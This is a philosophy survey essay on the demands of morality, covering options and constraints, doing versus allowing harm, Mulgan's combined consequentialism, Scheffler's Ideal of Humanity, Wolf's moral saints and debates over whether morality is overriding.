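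Woollard argues that if anything belongs to anyone, morality must include both a ban on doing harm, to protect people from others' behaviour, and a permission to allow harm, to protect them from others' needs. She thinks that at least our bodies belong to us. This answers Howard-Snyder by explaining why the ban is on doing harm. It also supports the moderate in the uncle case. You may let a stranger die rather than lose a large sum, because saving him would put your money at his service, but this gives you no claim on your uncle's life.

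Woollard tests the account on a rare tree, which has no belongings. Most people think it worse to destroy such a tree than to let one die. They would still accept destroying one to save several, but they don't accept killing one person to save several. On Woollard's account, we should spare the tree only because its loss would be bad, so preventing a larger loss can justify destroying it. A person also has authority over his body, and he keeps that authority even when killing him would save others.

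The two protections can also conflict. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) mention in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that an ordinary drive to the shops can affect who meets whom, and so may contribute to deaths centuries from now. If every such death counted against driving, the ban on harm would leave us little freedom to use our bodies. One might reply that the drive is just as likely to lead to benefits, but Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that doing good does not have the special importance of doing harm. Woollard's definition helps by excluding effects that depend on a series of unforeseeable coincidences, but she leaves open whether that exclusion matters morally.

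### Does belonging restate the conclusion?

Kagan's general complaint about justifications of options is that they only restate, in grander language, the claim that we have options. One might naturally make the same complaint about appeals to belonging. If something belongs to you only when others may not impose on it and you need not always give it up, then to say that your body belongs to you is already to claim that there are constraints and options. An extremist will not accept that your body belongs to you in this sense unless someone gives her a reason to.

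Two familiar arrangements show that each protection can exist without the other. A trustee controls a fund that nobody else may touch, but she has to spend it for the benefit of others. On Ross's theory, people are in much the same position with their own bodies, except that they count among the beneficiaries. On a village common, everyone may graze sheep for her own profit, but nobody may keep the others out. Scheffler's original theory leaves people in something like this position, since you may use your body for your own projects, but others may also use it when that would be best. Both arrangements are coherent. We may not want to say that a trustee's fund belongs to her, but we might still hold our bodies on similar terms.

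Woollard considers a related challenge, which she bases on Jonathan Bennett's work. Perhaps our bodies "belong*" to us rather than belong to us, where belonging* gives each person as strong a claim against others' allowing harm to her body as against their doing it. She replies that this would give each person a claim on everyone else's body, since others would have to use theirs to protect hers, and nobody would have much freedom. This reply works against Bennett's relation but not against the idea that we are trustees of our bodies, since a trustee has strong protection from interference and makes no special claim on anyone else. To show that we are more than trustees, Woollard needs a reason why people should be free to use their bodies for their own ends.

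Woollard's book offers three defences of the claim that our bodies belong to us. The first is that the claim is basic and needs no support. The second is that people could not commit themselves to long projects without confidence that the use of their bodies was up to them. An extremist can accept that, and give people as much confidence as would do the most good. Woollard puts most weight on the third, which appeals to respect and agency. She thinks denying the claim disrespects people who understand themselves as deeply connected to their bodies. She also thinks it deprives them of full agency, the ability to choose their own ends and pursue them over time, because they would always have to pursue whatever did most good.

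An extremist can agree that people are agents before she accepts any options, so the argument from agency does more than restate its conclusion. She will probably reply that a moral requirement doesn't stop anyone from choosing, since a person can choose to do wrong. But in 1991 Seana Shiffrin argued that moral autonomy requires a choice among permissible acts, not merely a choice between right and wrong. This seems correct, since a prisoner who can choose between eating his dinner and being beaten has little say over what he does.

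Still, a fairly demanding morality could leave people such choices. It might let you choose any career and any friends, provided you gave away half your salary. Shiffrin declined to say which options we need, and agency alone doesn't determine them. Woollard's step to options is therefore weaker than her step to constraints. A constraint already protects the trustee from interference, but she isn't free to spend the fund on herself.

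### Ownership and urgent need

Someone in desperate need may ask why it matters that the things he needs belong to you. According to *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (Bierson and Sigourney 2023), Thomas Aquinas thought that theft is always wrong but that a starving man may take the bread he needs. Aquinas said this isn't theft, because when the owner does not need the bread, the starving man's need makes it his own.

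This is especially awkward for Woollard because, on her account, ownership determines who is doing harm. If the surplus loaf is still yours, you merely allow the man to starve by taking it back. If his need has made it his, taking it back is like driving off in Victor's car, and the ban on doing harm protects him. The moderate can't settle this by saying that harming is worse than failing to help, because she must first know whose loaf it is to tell which you are doing.

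Woollard thinks that another person's need can sometimes override ownership. You must drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if this will seriously damage your car, though the car remains yours. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, an interview with Richard Marshall, she says you must save the child in the pond even if it ruins your suit, makes you miss a meeting worth £10,000 or will almost certainly leave you with broken legs. But she is inclined to think that you need not break your own legs as a way of saving him, and she doesn't think you have to die or accept permanent incapacity. She separates the two cases of broken legs because she thinks wading in is a harmless use of your body, even if it turns out badly, and so threatens your authority over it less.

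Woollard also thinks that morality can demand large sacrifices only if it demands them rarely, because otherwise our bodies and belongings would not remain mostly ours to use. She therefore limits such demands to emergencies in which we are personally involved, because we are nearby, are the only one who can help or have met the victim. For distant poverty, she thinks we must make regular contributions that are small enough to leave us in charge of our lives, though larger than most people in rich countries make now. This meets Kagan's demand that some aid be compulsory, and it supports a morality that requires more giving than ordinary morality does.

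But the idea of belonging explains only why there must be some limit on the total demanded of us, not why the limit should depend on personal involvement. Suppose a lottery assigned each of us one distant stranger every ten years, whom we had to save at great personal sacrifice. This demand would be as rare as those that arise from personal involvement, and it would leave us just as much in charge of our lives. A limit based on personal involvement can also fail to protect people. Someone who lives beside a dangerous beach may be the only person near a drowning swimmer every week. Either she must go in each time, which leaves her little control over her own time, or she is eventually permitted to stop, although she is as involved as ever. Woollard could say that the total excuses her, but then the limit depends on the size of the total rather than on whether she is involved.

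The argument is also stronger for bodies than for money. In *I, Me, Mine*, Woollard (2016) replies to the objection that if parents own their bodies, and we own what our property produces, then parents own their children. She holds that we have conclusive title to our bodies but only defeasible title to their fruits. Your title to your salary may then be less secure than your title to your body. She told Marshall that present holdings also come from a long history of oppression and exploitation, which weakens people's claims to what they have and strengthens their duties to help. A moderate therefore cannot defend spending $1,000 on a family holiday simply by appealing to ownership of her body.

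### Mattering in oneself

Kamm and Seth Lazar appeal to a person's moral status rather than to what belongs to her. Kamm uses status to explain why constraints forbid killing one innocent bystander even to stop two other killings. If the killing is permissible, then everyone, including the two potential victims, is the sort of being that others may kill for such a purpose. If it is wrong, everyone is more inviolable than that. Inviolability depends on what people may do to you, not on what actually happens to you, so the two victims keep this status even if nobody saves them. Killing the bystander would not increase respect for inviolability, because if it were permissible, everyone would be less inviolable.

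Kagan answered that people can also matter by being worth saving, and that a morality with constraints makes them less "saveable", since others may not do whatever it takes to rescue them. Kamm then needs to show that inviolability matters more than saveability. Even if she can, showing that a high status would be good to have does not show that we have it. Unlike many defences of constraints, her argument does at least explain why a constraint against killing is not just a goal of having fewer killings.

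As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises the argument for options, if we always had to promote the good, we would matter only as means to it and not as ends in ourselves. Lazar thinks a person would then be merely a place where good and bad things happen. The person's interests would help determine what she must do, but she would have no say in it.

In *Accommodating Options*, Lazar wants to allow agent-sacrificing options as well as agent-favouring ones. If you hurt your back at the gym because you are rushing to a presentation, you have been stupid but not immoral. If you would enjoy a holiday in Fiji appreciably more than a friend would enjoy one in Belgium, you may still pay for your friend's trip instead of your own. Scheffler's rationale had trouble with such sacrifices, but they are easy to allow if a person is in charge of her own interests.

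Lazar explains them while accepting that your own interests matter morally to you. They matter as much as anyone's, but you may give up your interests. Suppose you find some manna from heaven, which would give you 100 units of happiness or another person 10. If nobody has a prior claim to it and you both start equally well off, it is best that you get it because you would benefit more, so you don't need a right to be selfish to justify taking it.

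An extremist can object that she does not treat people merely as means. When she says that you must die to save two strangers, she counts your life fully and wishes that you could live too. If mattering as an end just means not always having to do what is best, Kagan can again object that this only restates the claim that we have options. Lazar can reply that his idea is more than a new name for options, because it also explains their limits: other people matter in themselves too, so you must sometimes make reasonable sacrifices for them. But this still doesn't show that having moral status makes us free to do less than the best, whereas a ban on killing follows more naturally from the thought that others may not treat us as material.

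### Rights against yourself

Muñoz derives options from the rights that protect people from each other. In *What We Owe to Ourselves*, he argues that you have the same rights against yourself as against anyone else. Because your kidney is yours, I have no right to take it for a stranger who needs it more. You hold the same right against yourself, so you can give the same reason for keeping the kidney when morality seems to demand that you give it up.

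The idea that we have rights against ourselves sounds paradoxical, and Marcus Singer explained why in 1959. If you have a duty to someone, she has a right against you, and so she can release you from the duty. But nobody can release herself from a duty, so there are no duties to oneself. Muñoz replies that people can release themselves. A critic may then say that a right against oneself is useless, because you have no more reason to respect it than to obey a law you could repeal by waving your hand.

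Muñoz accepts that the right gives you no reason to keep your kidney, and he thinks a moderate should want this result. If you decide to donate, you waive the right, so you wrong nobody and your gift is no less good. If you have not waived it, you can still cite it to justify keeping the kidney. The right therefore permits you to keep the kidney without giving you a reason that would make donating a mistake. This avoids the problem Kagan found in Nagel, and it doesn't depend on your interests being especially important.

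It also closes part of the gap between a thin right and a full one. Muñoz can say that if your right defeats the stranger's need when I want to take your kidney, we need some explanation of why it should not also defeat that need when you are deciding whether to donate it. But he assumes that we have rights against other people and gives no new argument for constraints to someone who doubts them, so he needs Quinn's, Woollard's or Kamm's argument for that step.

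Muñoz's step to options has a different weakness. If your rights against yourself are exactly like your rights against others, your options should be as wide as the constraints that protect you. Many moderates think you must give a pint of blood to save a stranger, though nobody may strap you down and take it. But if the same right is at stake in both cases, and it is strong enough to forbid a doctor from taking your blood to save a life, it should be strong enough to let you refuse. Muñoz could plausibly reply that strapping someone down violates other rights besides her right to her blood, but you hold those rights against yourself too, and you can waive them all by holding out your arm. Similarly, dragging an unwilling bystander into a pond to save a child might violate her rights over her body, yet she must wade in herself. Muñoz says that our rights let us block moral demands "within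 reasonable limits", but to find those limits at the pond, the moderate still has to compare the bystander's loss with the child's.

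## Can a consequentialist theory contain both options and constraints?

Philosophers who ground options in rights still have to compare people's losses when they ask how far those rights extend. Consequentialists start with such comparisons, and some have tried to arrive at moderate morality by revising consequentialism to include options and constraints. If one of these revisions succeeds, a moderate can accept Kagan's claim that there is a standing reason to promote the good and still keep most of her verdicts.

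*Understanding Utilitarianism* (Mulgan 2007) describes a case in which a consequentialist theory would need a constraint. You are the sheriff of an isolated town where most people believe Bob committed a murder. You know he is innocent, but unless you hang him there will be a riot and several people will die. Simple consequentialism requires you to hang Bob.

In *The Demands of Consequentialism* (2001), Tim Mulgan proposed a less demanding form of consequentialism, which he called combined consequentialism because it applies different consequentialist principles to different kinds of choice.

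### What is wrong with the simpler theories?

Mulgan's 1994 thesis, also called *The Demands of Consequentialism*, begins with a woman named Affluent, who already gives a good deal to charity. She can afford either another donation or music lessons for her children, and she buys the lessons, knowing that the donation would have done far more good. According to simple consequentialism, she acts wrongly, which Mulgan finds unreasonable. Kagan would accept the verdict, and Mulgan says little in reply except that accepting it has little intuitive appeal.

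A consequentialist might say that Affluent acts wrongly but deserves no blame. Parfit said this about Clare, who gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. Like Juan's trip to see Linda, her act comes from a love that may do more good overall. Mulgan accepts this about Clare for the sake of argument but denies that it covers Affluent. If Affluent's motives had been impartial, she would have regularly given large sums, which would have done enough good to greatly outweigh her children's loss. Parfit also imagined a second Clare, who saves her child's life instead of several strangers' lives and has the excuse that she had no reason to expect such a choice. Affluent doesn't have that excuse, because she has known for years that charities would ask her for money.

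Rule-consequentialism, which Brad Hooker defends, looks more promising because it can already contain both options and constraints. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an act is right if it conforms to the set of rules that would have the best consequences over time if a large majority of people in your society, say 90%, internalised them. Those rules would surely forbid sheriffs from hanging innocent people, since people would not feel safe if sheriffs did so whenever it seemed useful. The rules would also let people keep much of their money, because a very demanding rule does little good if people ignore it, and teaching them to obey it might take vast resources.

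It is unclear how much people could keep. Suppose people would obey a rule to give $10,000 a year 30% of the time, and a rule to give $2,000 a year 80% of the time. The first rule would raise an average of $3,000 per person and the second only $1,600, so the more demanding rule may be better even though people usually break it.

Mulgan's main complaint, which he makes against almost all his rivals, is the "wrong facts" objection. Kumar's review of *The Demands of Consequentialism* explains that, on the theories Mulgan criticises, what you must do for the needy depends closely on how many people are in need, how many others will help and how large a collective effort would be enough. Suppose the best rules require each well-off person to pay an equal share of the cost of ending extreme poverty. If there are a billion well-off people and the cost is $200 billion a year, you owe $200. If the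 cost is $2 trillion, you owe $2,000. Mulgan finds it implausible that you need to be an expert on economics and world politics to know your duty. He also thinks that people cannot plan their lives if their duties change whenever these facts do. Their only sensible plan would be to stand ready for whatever morality turned out to require, which the revised theories were supposed to spare them.

The objection does not apply to satisficing consequentialism, which Mulgan rejects for other reasons. That theory lets people do less good than they could even when doing more would take no effort. Liam Murphy's cooperative principle asks you to do only what would be your share if everyone did theirs. But suppose you and another person could save someone's life for $20, and the other person refuses to pay his $10. The principle gives you no duty to pay the whole $20. According to the Encyclopedia, Mulgan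 and others criticise this kind of result. And if two people are drowning and only you can save them, the principle still requires you to give up your life to do so.

Mulgan also agrees with Kagan that Scheffler's prerogative, without constraints, would let people harm others for their own benefit. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, Mulgan (1997) adds an objection and sketches an improved prerogative, in which people's protection is not simply proportional to what they stand to lose.

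### Two parts of a good life, two realms of choice

Mulgan's own theory begins with an account of well-being, which he divides into needs and goals. Needs are the things people must have to act as agents at all, such as food, shelter and freedom from suffering. It does not matter how people get them. Food meets a hungry man's need whether he grew it or a stranger sent it. Achieving a goal, however, makes your life better only if you freely chose or wholeheartedly endorse the goal and achieved it through your own activity. If your goal is to climb a mountain, being flown to the summit by helicopter does not achieve it.

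Kumar thinks this distinction explains why arguments like Singer's leave people uneasy. These arguments focus on needs, so it is easy to forget how much a heavy duty to meet those needs would set back the giver's goals, which are also part of well-being.

Mulgan then separates two realms of moral choice. In the *realm of reciprocity*, which rule-consequentialism governs, rough equals who can benefit from dealing with one another decide how to treat each other as they pursue their goals. In the *realm of necessity*, which simple consequentialism governs, they decide whether to help people who lack what they need to take part, such as famine victims. This division fits the account of well-being. If it doesn't matter how people's needs are met, we may as well meet them in whatever way does the most good. But we cannot achieve other people's goals for them, so the best we can do is maintain conditions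 in which they can pursue goals themselves, and reliable rules are a large part of those conditions.

To balance the two realms, Mulgan adapts Scheffler's prerogative. In Kumar's example, you choose between a holiday in Tuscany and a gift to Oxfam. You compare the good the money would do for people in need with what you would lose by giving up the holiday, judged from your own point of view and multiplied by some number. Your own point of view matters because you would lose some control over your life as well as enjoyment. Kumar describes the multiplier as fixed. But the Encyclopedia cites Mulgan's book for the idea that a permission may have more weight when more is at stake for the agent, and he had argued for something similar in his thesis.

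### Ruth's $5,000

Suppose that Ruth has $5,000 to spare. She could give it to a famine agency or buy a share in a glider, but she has promised it to a colleague, Daniel, who enrolled on a course because he was relying on her promise. The money would do 100 units of good for famine victims, 12 for Ruth if she buys the share, or 10 for Daniel.

If we leave the famine aside, buying the glider would do slightly more good than paying for the course. But the best rules for people pursuing goals alongside one another include a rule to keep promises, since Daniel could not have made plans if Ruth were free to break her promise whenever something slightly better turned up. She must pay him, so here the theory contains a constraint.

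Now suppose Ruth promised Daniel nothing, and he would gain 15 units from the money. She may still buy the glider, because people could hardly pursue their own goals if anyone who would gain more from their money had a right to it. The rules therefore give her an option.

If Ruth has made no promise and is choosing between the glider and the famine agency, her option comes from the prerogative instead. With a multiplier of 10, her 12 units count as 120, which is more than 100, so she may buy the glider. She may also give the money away.

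| Ruth's choice | Better outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Glider (12) or the money she promised Daniel (10) | Glider | She must pay Daniel (a constraint) |
| Glider (12) or an unpromised gift to Daniel (15) | Gift | She may do either (an option) |
| Glider (12 × 10 = 120) or famine relief (100) | Famine relief | She may do either (an option) |
| The money she promised Daniel (10) or famine relief (100) | Famine relief | Unclear |

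The last choice is the difficult one. The prerogative depends on how the needs of famine victims compare with what Ruth herself would lose, and she might lose very little by breaking her promise. If nothing else counts, she must give Daniel's money to the famine agency, and well-off people must break most of their promises whenever the money or time would do more good elsewhere. Most moderates would prefer to let the rule about promises limit what she owes to people in need, but then the theory needs a second way of balancing the realms, to determine how much need it takes to override a constraint.

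### Who is in which realm?

The sheriff's choice is hard to assign to either realm. The people who will die in the riot are about to lose everything they need to act as agents. If urgent need places a choice in the realm of necessity, simple consequentialism applies and the sheriff must hang Bob. To avoid this, Mulgan could classify choices by how the people involved are related. Bob, the sheriff and the rioters' victims all belong to one community, so its rules apply and the sheriff must not hang Bob.

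But people outside the community then have less protection. Suppose the surgeon works in a refugee camp, where his visitor and five patients are all destitute. All six are in the realm of necessity, where the principle is to do the most good, so he must take the visitor's organs. On this reading, constraints protect Ruth's colleague but not the poorest people in the world. Any sensible version of the theory would extend the rule against killing to everyone. But then the reason for the rule could not be that the victim is someone we deal with to our mutual advantage.

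The distinction between needs and goals is principled, but it doesn't separate one group of people from another. Daniel has needs, and famine victims have goals they cannot pursue. Kumar similarly calls Mulgan's talk of two realms somewhat misleading, because people in the realm of necessity are perfectly capable of living the kind of life led in the realm of reciprocity.

The boundary also matters for harm done for private gain. The nephew may not kill his rich uncle, because both belong to the community and its rules forbid murder. But a factory owner might save money worth 12 units to him by letting waste run into a river that a destitute village drinks from, harming the villagers by 100 units. With a multiplier of 10, his gain counts as 120, so the calculation that allowed Ruth to buy the glider seems to allow him to poison the river. Mulgan could limit the prerogative to failures to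 help, but then he would have to explain why harming is different. If he explains it by the benefits of having a rule against harm, the rule has to cover the villagers too.

### Does need swamp everything else?

Kumar doubts that combined consequentialism is any less demanding than the theories Mulgan rejects. To see how much it might demand, suppose that Ruth earns $120,000 after tax. The $5,000 she would miss least is worth 1 unit to her, the next $5,000 is worth 2, and so on up to 24. She may keep each $5,000 only if its worth to her, times the multiplier, at least equals the good it would do for people in need.

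| Multiplier | Good done by each $5,000 of aid | Ruth must give |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 100 | $45,000 |
| 5 | 100 | $95,000 |
| 10 | 200 | $95,000 |

Philips (2007), in *Affluent in the Face of Poverty*, argues that we ought to do great good when it costs us little, such as by donating a tenth of our income, which would be $12,000 for Ruth. Even a multiplier of 20 would require her to give more. Mulgan could answer that morality demands a great deal in the present state of the world, and according to Kumar he accepts that it may leave less room for our goals than we would like. The last line of the table is more awkward for him, because if aid agencies became twice as effective, Ruth would have to give away more than twice as much. What she must do therefore still depends on facts that she cannot predict. This seems to be a milder form of the wrong facts objection, since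 Ruth needs to know only what her own money would achieve, not the total cost of ending poverty.

Kumar's other, deeper objection is that if the ultimate aim is to promote well-being, and well-being includes the pursuit of goals, feeding the hungry also helps people to pursue goals. Enormous sacrifices now might lead to a world in which nobody starves and far more people live autonomously than ever before, and Kumar sees no reason why a consequentialist should object to demanding such sacrifices. Kagan gave much the same reply to the defence of options based on the value of commitments. Mulgan's multiplier protects Ruth's goals, but the value of goals does not explain why hers should count ten times as much as a famine victim's when she is the one deciding.

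Kumar concludes that Mulgan has the relation between well-being and autonomy backwards. In Kumar's view, we should care about people's well-being because we respect their ability to govern their own lives, and this respect can limit what we may demand of them for the sake of well-being. He recommends a view like T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which is based on such respect and is not consequentialist.

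### Myers and fair cooperation

Robert Myers sought a single source for options and constraints, which he calls prerogatives and restrictions. He set out the idea in a 1994 article, *Prerogatives and Restrictions from the Cooperative Point of View*, and developed it in a later book, *Self-Governance and Cooperation*. He regards morality as a joint project to promote the overall good on terms that are fair to everyone involved. He agrees with Kagan that we have reason to promote the good, but thinks fairness limits how we may pursue it and how much each of us must contribute.

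Myers thinks it would be unfair to require people to subordinate everything else they value to impartial beneficence, because being true to all of one's values is an important ideal. He concludes that people have a prerogative to give their own concerns extra weight. This prerogative covers only failures to help, so it does not allow the nephew to kill his uncle or the factory owner to poison the river. Scheffler's no-harm prerogative has the same limit, but Scheffler did not accept constraints, while Myers holds that fair cooperation requires constraints as well as the prerogative.

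This view avoids Mulgan's problem about the boundary, because terms that are fair to everyone must be fair to the villagers, whichever realm they are in. But if it is unfair to make Ruth give up her glider for the general good, it seems much more unfair that famine victims cannot act on any of their values. An extremist will say that fair terms would therefore require a great deal of Ruth. Myers could reply that we should judge the fairness of what morality requires of Ruth separately from the fairness of how the world treats famine victims. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the demands on Ruth matter in a way that other people's losses do not, and Kagan wanted moderates to explain why.

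The constraint against killing raises a further problem. Suppose two of three people will be murdered unless someone kills the third. If none of them knows which of the three he will be, each has a one in three chance of dying under a rule that allows the killing and a two in three chance under a rule that forbids it. If fair terms are those that everyone has reason to accept in advance, they might well allow the killing. Myers's ideal of being true to one's values doesn't obviously help, since it might give the would-be killer a reason to refuse without making it wrong for him to kill.

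Myers can avoid this result by denying that fairness is a matter of everyone's prospects. Myers's book treats impartial beneficence and rights that protect individual freedom as equally fundamental. If they are, the people in the example have a right not to be killed that does not depend on whether respecting it improves their prospects. This secures the constraint, but the aim of promoting the good no longer explains it, and to that extent the theory is no longer consequentialist.

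## Must morality fit an ordinary human life?

When people become convinced that something they plan to do is wrong, they usually conclude that they shouldn't do it. Someone who says "I know it's wrong, but the money is good" seems to be making a mistake. This reaction reflects *overridingness*, the claim that it is never rational to knowingly act against a moral requirement. A moderate can use this claim to argue for options, because a morality with that much authority cannot demand sacrifices that people have good reason to refuse.

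### From authority to moderate demands

The argument has two premises.

1. If morality requires you to do something, you have decisive reason to do it.
2. You do not always have decisive reason to do what would have the best outcome.

It follows that morality does not always require the best outcome. For example, if you have sufficient reason to spend your $1,000 on the family holiday, you have no duty to send it to the food agency. The moderate should add that you also have sufficient reason to send it. Otherwise her view will imply that generosity is irrational, as Nagel's did.

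Sarah Stroud defended an argument of this kind in "Moral Overridingness and Moral Theory" (1998). She thought we should hope that morality is overriding, and pointed out that whether it is overriding depends partly on which moral theory is true. A theory with extreme demands makes it hard to believe that morality is overriding, so its defenders carry a burden of proof. Her conclusion is modest, since an extremist might meet that burden.

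The practice of blame gives one reason to accept the first premise. In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore distinguishes what you ought to do from what you have an obligation to do. He ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day, but he must at least send a card, and he deserves blame only if he fails to do that without an excuse. If you blame someone who had sufficient reason for what she did, she can answer that she took account of all her reasons, including the moral ones, and responded to them correctly. It is hard to see what she should feel guilty about.

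The second premise is less secure. The claim that you have sufficient reason to take the holiday is very close to the claim that you may take it, and an extremist will deny both. The moderate therefore needs evidence about our reasons that doesn't depend on her own moral judgments. She could point out that sensible people regularly take holidays without feeling irrational, but this is weak evidence, because comfortable people have always thought they had sufficient reason to keep what they have.

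### Scheffler's Human Morality

In 1982 Scheffler argued from the independence of the personal point of view that a theory could sensibly include a prerogative. In *Human Morality* (1992) he asked more broadly how morality fits into a person's life. He distinguished morality's *content* (what it requires) from its *scope* (how much of our conduct is open to moral assessment) and its *authority* (how its requirements compare with our other reasons).

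These distinctions allow several responses to a theory that seems to demand too much. You can accept the demands and conclude that nearly everyone lives badly, or you can reject the theory. You can also keep the theory and deny that morality always overrides other considerations, or that it applies to every part of life. Scheffler rejected the claim that parts of life fall outside morality. A man practising the piano at home probably does nothing wrong, but he does if he hears his neighbour calling for help and keeps playing. Morality applied to his practice all along, and the practice was permissible only because of what morality requires.

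Scheffler therefore looked for freedom in the content of morality. He argued for a moderate morality, which leaves people free to live as they like much of the time but can sometimes demand a great deal. It might require you to go to prison rather than give evidence that you know will convict an innocent man, but it would not require you to treat every free evening as a resource for doing good.

He traced the disagreement about demands to two ideals. On the *Ideal of Purity*, moral considerations come from a standpoint quite separate from anyone's own interests, and people act morally by rising above them. On the *Ideal of Humanity*, morality addresses human beings as they are, and they can combine moral concerns with the rest of a satisfying life. Suppose a woman visits her lonely father every Sunday, partly for his sake and partly because she enjoys his company. Someone attracted to Purity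 will wonder how much moral credit she deserves. On the Ideal of Humanity, her mixed motives are not suspicious, because moral concern normally works this way in a decent life.

The ideal of Purity suggests that morality has authority because it is independent of our interests, which gives us no reason to expect its demands to stop when they begin to harm those interests. The ideal of Humanity suggests that morality has authority partly because it can be important to beings like us. A morality that nobody could live by without giving up most of what she cares about would then lose that source of authority. Scheffler favoured Humanity, though he recognised that Purity also has deep roots in our thinking. He supported his view with an account of moral psychology in which moral motives develop early in life alongside our attachments to other people.

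The Ideal of Humanity makes a strong case against a morality that leaves no room for anything else. But it doesn't show that ordinary morality sets the right limits. A doctor who gives away 40% of her salary may have close friends, happy children and work she loves, and her moral concerns are better integrated into her life than most people's. The ideal seems to permit a morality that requires this of everyone who could do the same.

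### Changing the arrangements

Another worry is that a morality fitted to people as they are may also be fitted to their vices. A slaveholder whose house, income and social position all depended on slavery would have found abolition very hard to reconcile with the rest of his life. If that counted against his duty to free his slaves, the Ideal of Humanity would excuse complacency.

Scheffler answered that the amount of conflict between morality and self-interest is not fixed, because it depends partly on social and political arrangements, which people can change. A nurse on an understaffed ward, for example, may have to choose every evening between her patients and her own children. If the hospital hired enough staff, she would rarely face that choice, although her duties to both would be the same. Similarly, if governments paid for famine relief out of taxes, people would less often have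 to choose between taking a holiday and saving a stranger. Scheffler thought that reducing such conflicts was a practical task for society, which a philosopher could not complete by finding the right theory.

This is a good reply to the slaveholder, because his difficulty came from an institution that he had every reason to help abolish. It is less useful against Kagan, because an extremist also wants better hospitals and more public aid, and will tell you to campaign for them if that would do the most good. Meanwhile the ward is still short of staff and the nurse has to decide what to do tonight. Better arrangements would make conflicts rarer, but we would still need to know who should give way in those that remain.

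### Moral saints

Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) is the best-known argument that a very moral life can be an unattractive one. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every act is as morally good as possible. One kind, the Loving Saint, finds happiness in the happiness of others and gives up other things gladly. The other, the Rational Saint, wants what most of us want but sacrifices it out of duty.

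Neither saint has much time for anything else. A saint who is always feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. Wolf thought he would also have to give up some traits that we like in people, such as a sarcastic wit, because there would usually be something kinder to say. She was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints, and thought there was "a limit to how much morality we can stand" in other people.

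Wolf denied that it is always better to be morally better. She argued that we also judge lives from what she called the point of view of individual perfection, which concerns the kinds of interests it would be good for a person to have, and that no rule settles in advance which judgement should prevail. She did not propose to make morality less demanding, and she thought it would be a distortion to count oboe-playing as a moral achievement so that moral people could have time for it.

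Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" is more of a problem for Kagan than for moderates. Moderates think that saints go far beyond their duty, so they can agree with Wolf that most of us have no reason to become one. Kagan's theory, however, requires well-off people to live very much like saints. Portmore imagines a young person who becomes an investment banker to earn money for charity and lives on $35,000 a year in New York, with several roommates, no children and no expensive hobbies. He uses his time off work to recover from giving a kidney to a stranger. Portmore grants, at least for the sake of argument, that this life is morally best, but he thinks people have good reason to want a more rounded one.

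Kagan can reply that the lives saved justify a dull life. In *Too Much Morality* (2007), Stephen Finlay describes Wolf's criticisms of sainthood as partly "quasi-aesthetic", since they concern how a saint looks to other people, and notes her concession that sainthood might be in some saints' interests. If her argument is only that saints are unappealing, it does little to show that anyone may keep his money while strangers starve. It is stronger as a claim about reasons. People who love music think it is worth their time, and do not regard their love of it as a weakness to be tolerated.

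### Can an extremist let morality lose?

Dale Dorsey argued in "Weak Anti-Rationalism and the Demands of Morality" (2012) that complaints about demandingness may not count against consequentialism. It seems rational to spend some of your money on your family even when it would do more good elsewhere. But this may show only that moral requirements do not always give us decisive reasons. Spending the money on your family would then be wrong but rational. Dorsey defended a similar view of morality's authority in his book *The Limits of Moral Authority* (2016).

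Finlay argues that morality is concerned only with other people's interests. Suppose a man trapped in a crowded, burning building holds back from the exit so that others can escape. We might call him foolish, but it would be absurd to call him immoral for sacrificing too much. On this view, morality is even more demanding than Kagan's extremism. If you give up ten units of good so that a stranger gains nine, Kagan's extremist thinks you acted wrongly because your own good counts too, but Finlay doesn't count your good at all.

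Finlay avoids the conclusion that we should live this way by denying that morality has any special rational authority. He points out that you can seriously ask why you should do what is right, whereas the idea that gratuitous cruelty might turn out to be right seems incoherent. This is fair evidence that overridingness is not part of the meaning of "morality", though, as he admits, morality could still be overriding. In his view, nobody can escape moral criticism, because a community expects everyone to conform to its code whether or not they care about it.

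He explains supererogation in the same way. An act goes beyond the call of duty if you morally ought to do it but other people don't expect you to. This explains why nobody complains about the holiday, but the moderate makes a stronger claim. She thinks you do nothing wrong by going, even in a town full of extremists who expect you to stay at home.

An extremist who accepts that it is often rational to act immorally must also say when it is. Suppose she grants that keeping $10,000 while a stranger dies is wrong but rational. If she rejects constraints against doing harm, as Kagan does, she must say the same about killing your uncle for $10,000, at least if you would feel no remorse and wouldn't be caught.

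The uncle problem is therefore now about what reason permits rather than what morality permits. Finlay would say that it is better to ask how important morality is to a person, and that the answer depends on what she is disposed to care about. On this view, we can tell the nephew that he acts wrongly, but perhaps not that he has any reason to care.

Ross's position is better suited to this strategy. He could admit that people sometimes rationally neglect their duty to do the most good and still hold that the duty not to kill almost always prevails, because it is a separate and much stronger duty. An extremist who accepts no constraints can't say this. She would do better to insist that morality always takes priority and that most of us live badly. Finlay places Kagan roughly here, among the few philosophers who think that reason itself requires extreme sacrifice.

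### Would vivid beliefs move us?

In the last part of his book, Kagan examined the positive argument from the value of commitments and another he called the negative argument, because it appeals to something people lack, the motivation to comply. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A moral requirement must rest on a reason that can motivate the person it applies to.
2. People are strongly biased towards their own interests.
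3. When a sacrifice is large, the reason to promote the good therefore cannot move them to make it.
4. So there is no requirement to make it.

The argument depends on what "can motivate" means. The defender has to mean that the reason would move people under better conditions, for instance if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. If the reason had to move people as they are, a man too lazy to press a button would have no duty to press it.

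Kagan agreed to this and added another condition. He distinguished pale beliefs, which we hold without really taking in what they mean, from vivid ones. Prudence gives the clearest examples. A man may know that if he stops taking his tablets now he will be seriously ill next year, and still stop because they make him queasy. We still think he has decisive reason to take them, but we say that his belief about next year's illness is pale, and that he would take them if it were as vivid to him as the queasiness. According to Kagan, the same is true of our beliefs about other people. Nearly everyone knows that children are dying of hunger, but hardly anyone grasps this as vividly as her own toothache. If we did, we would tend to act as the impartial standpoint requires.

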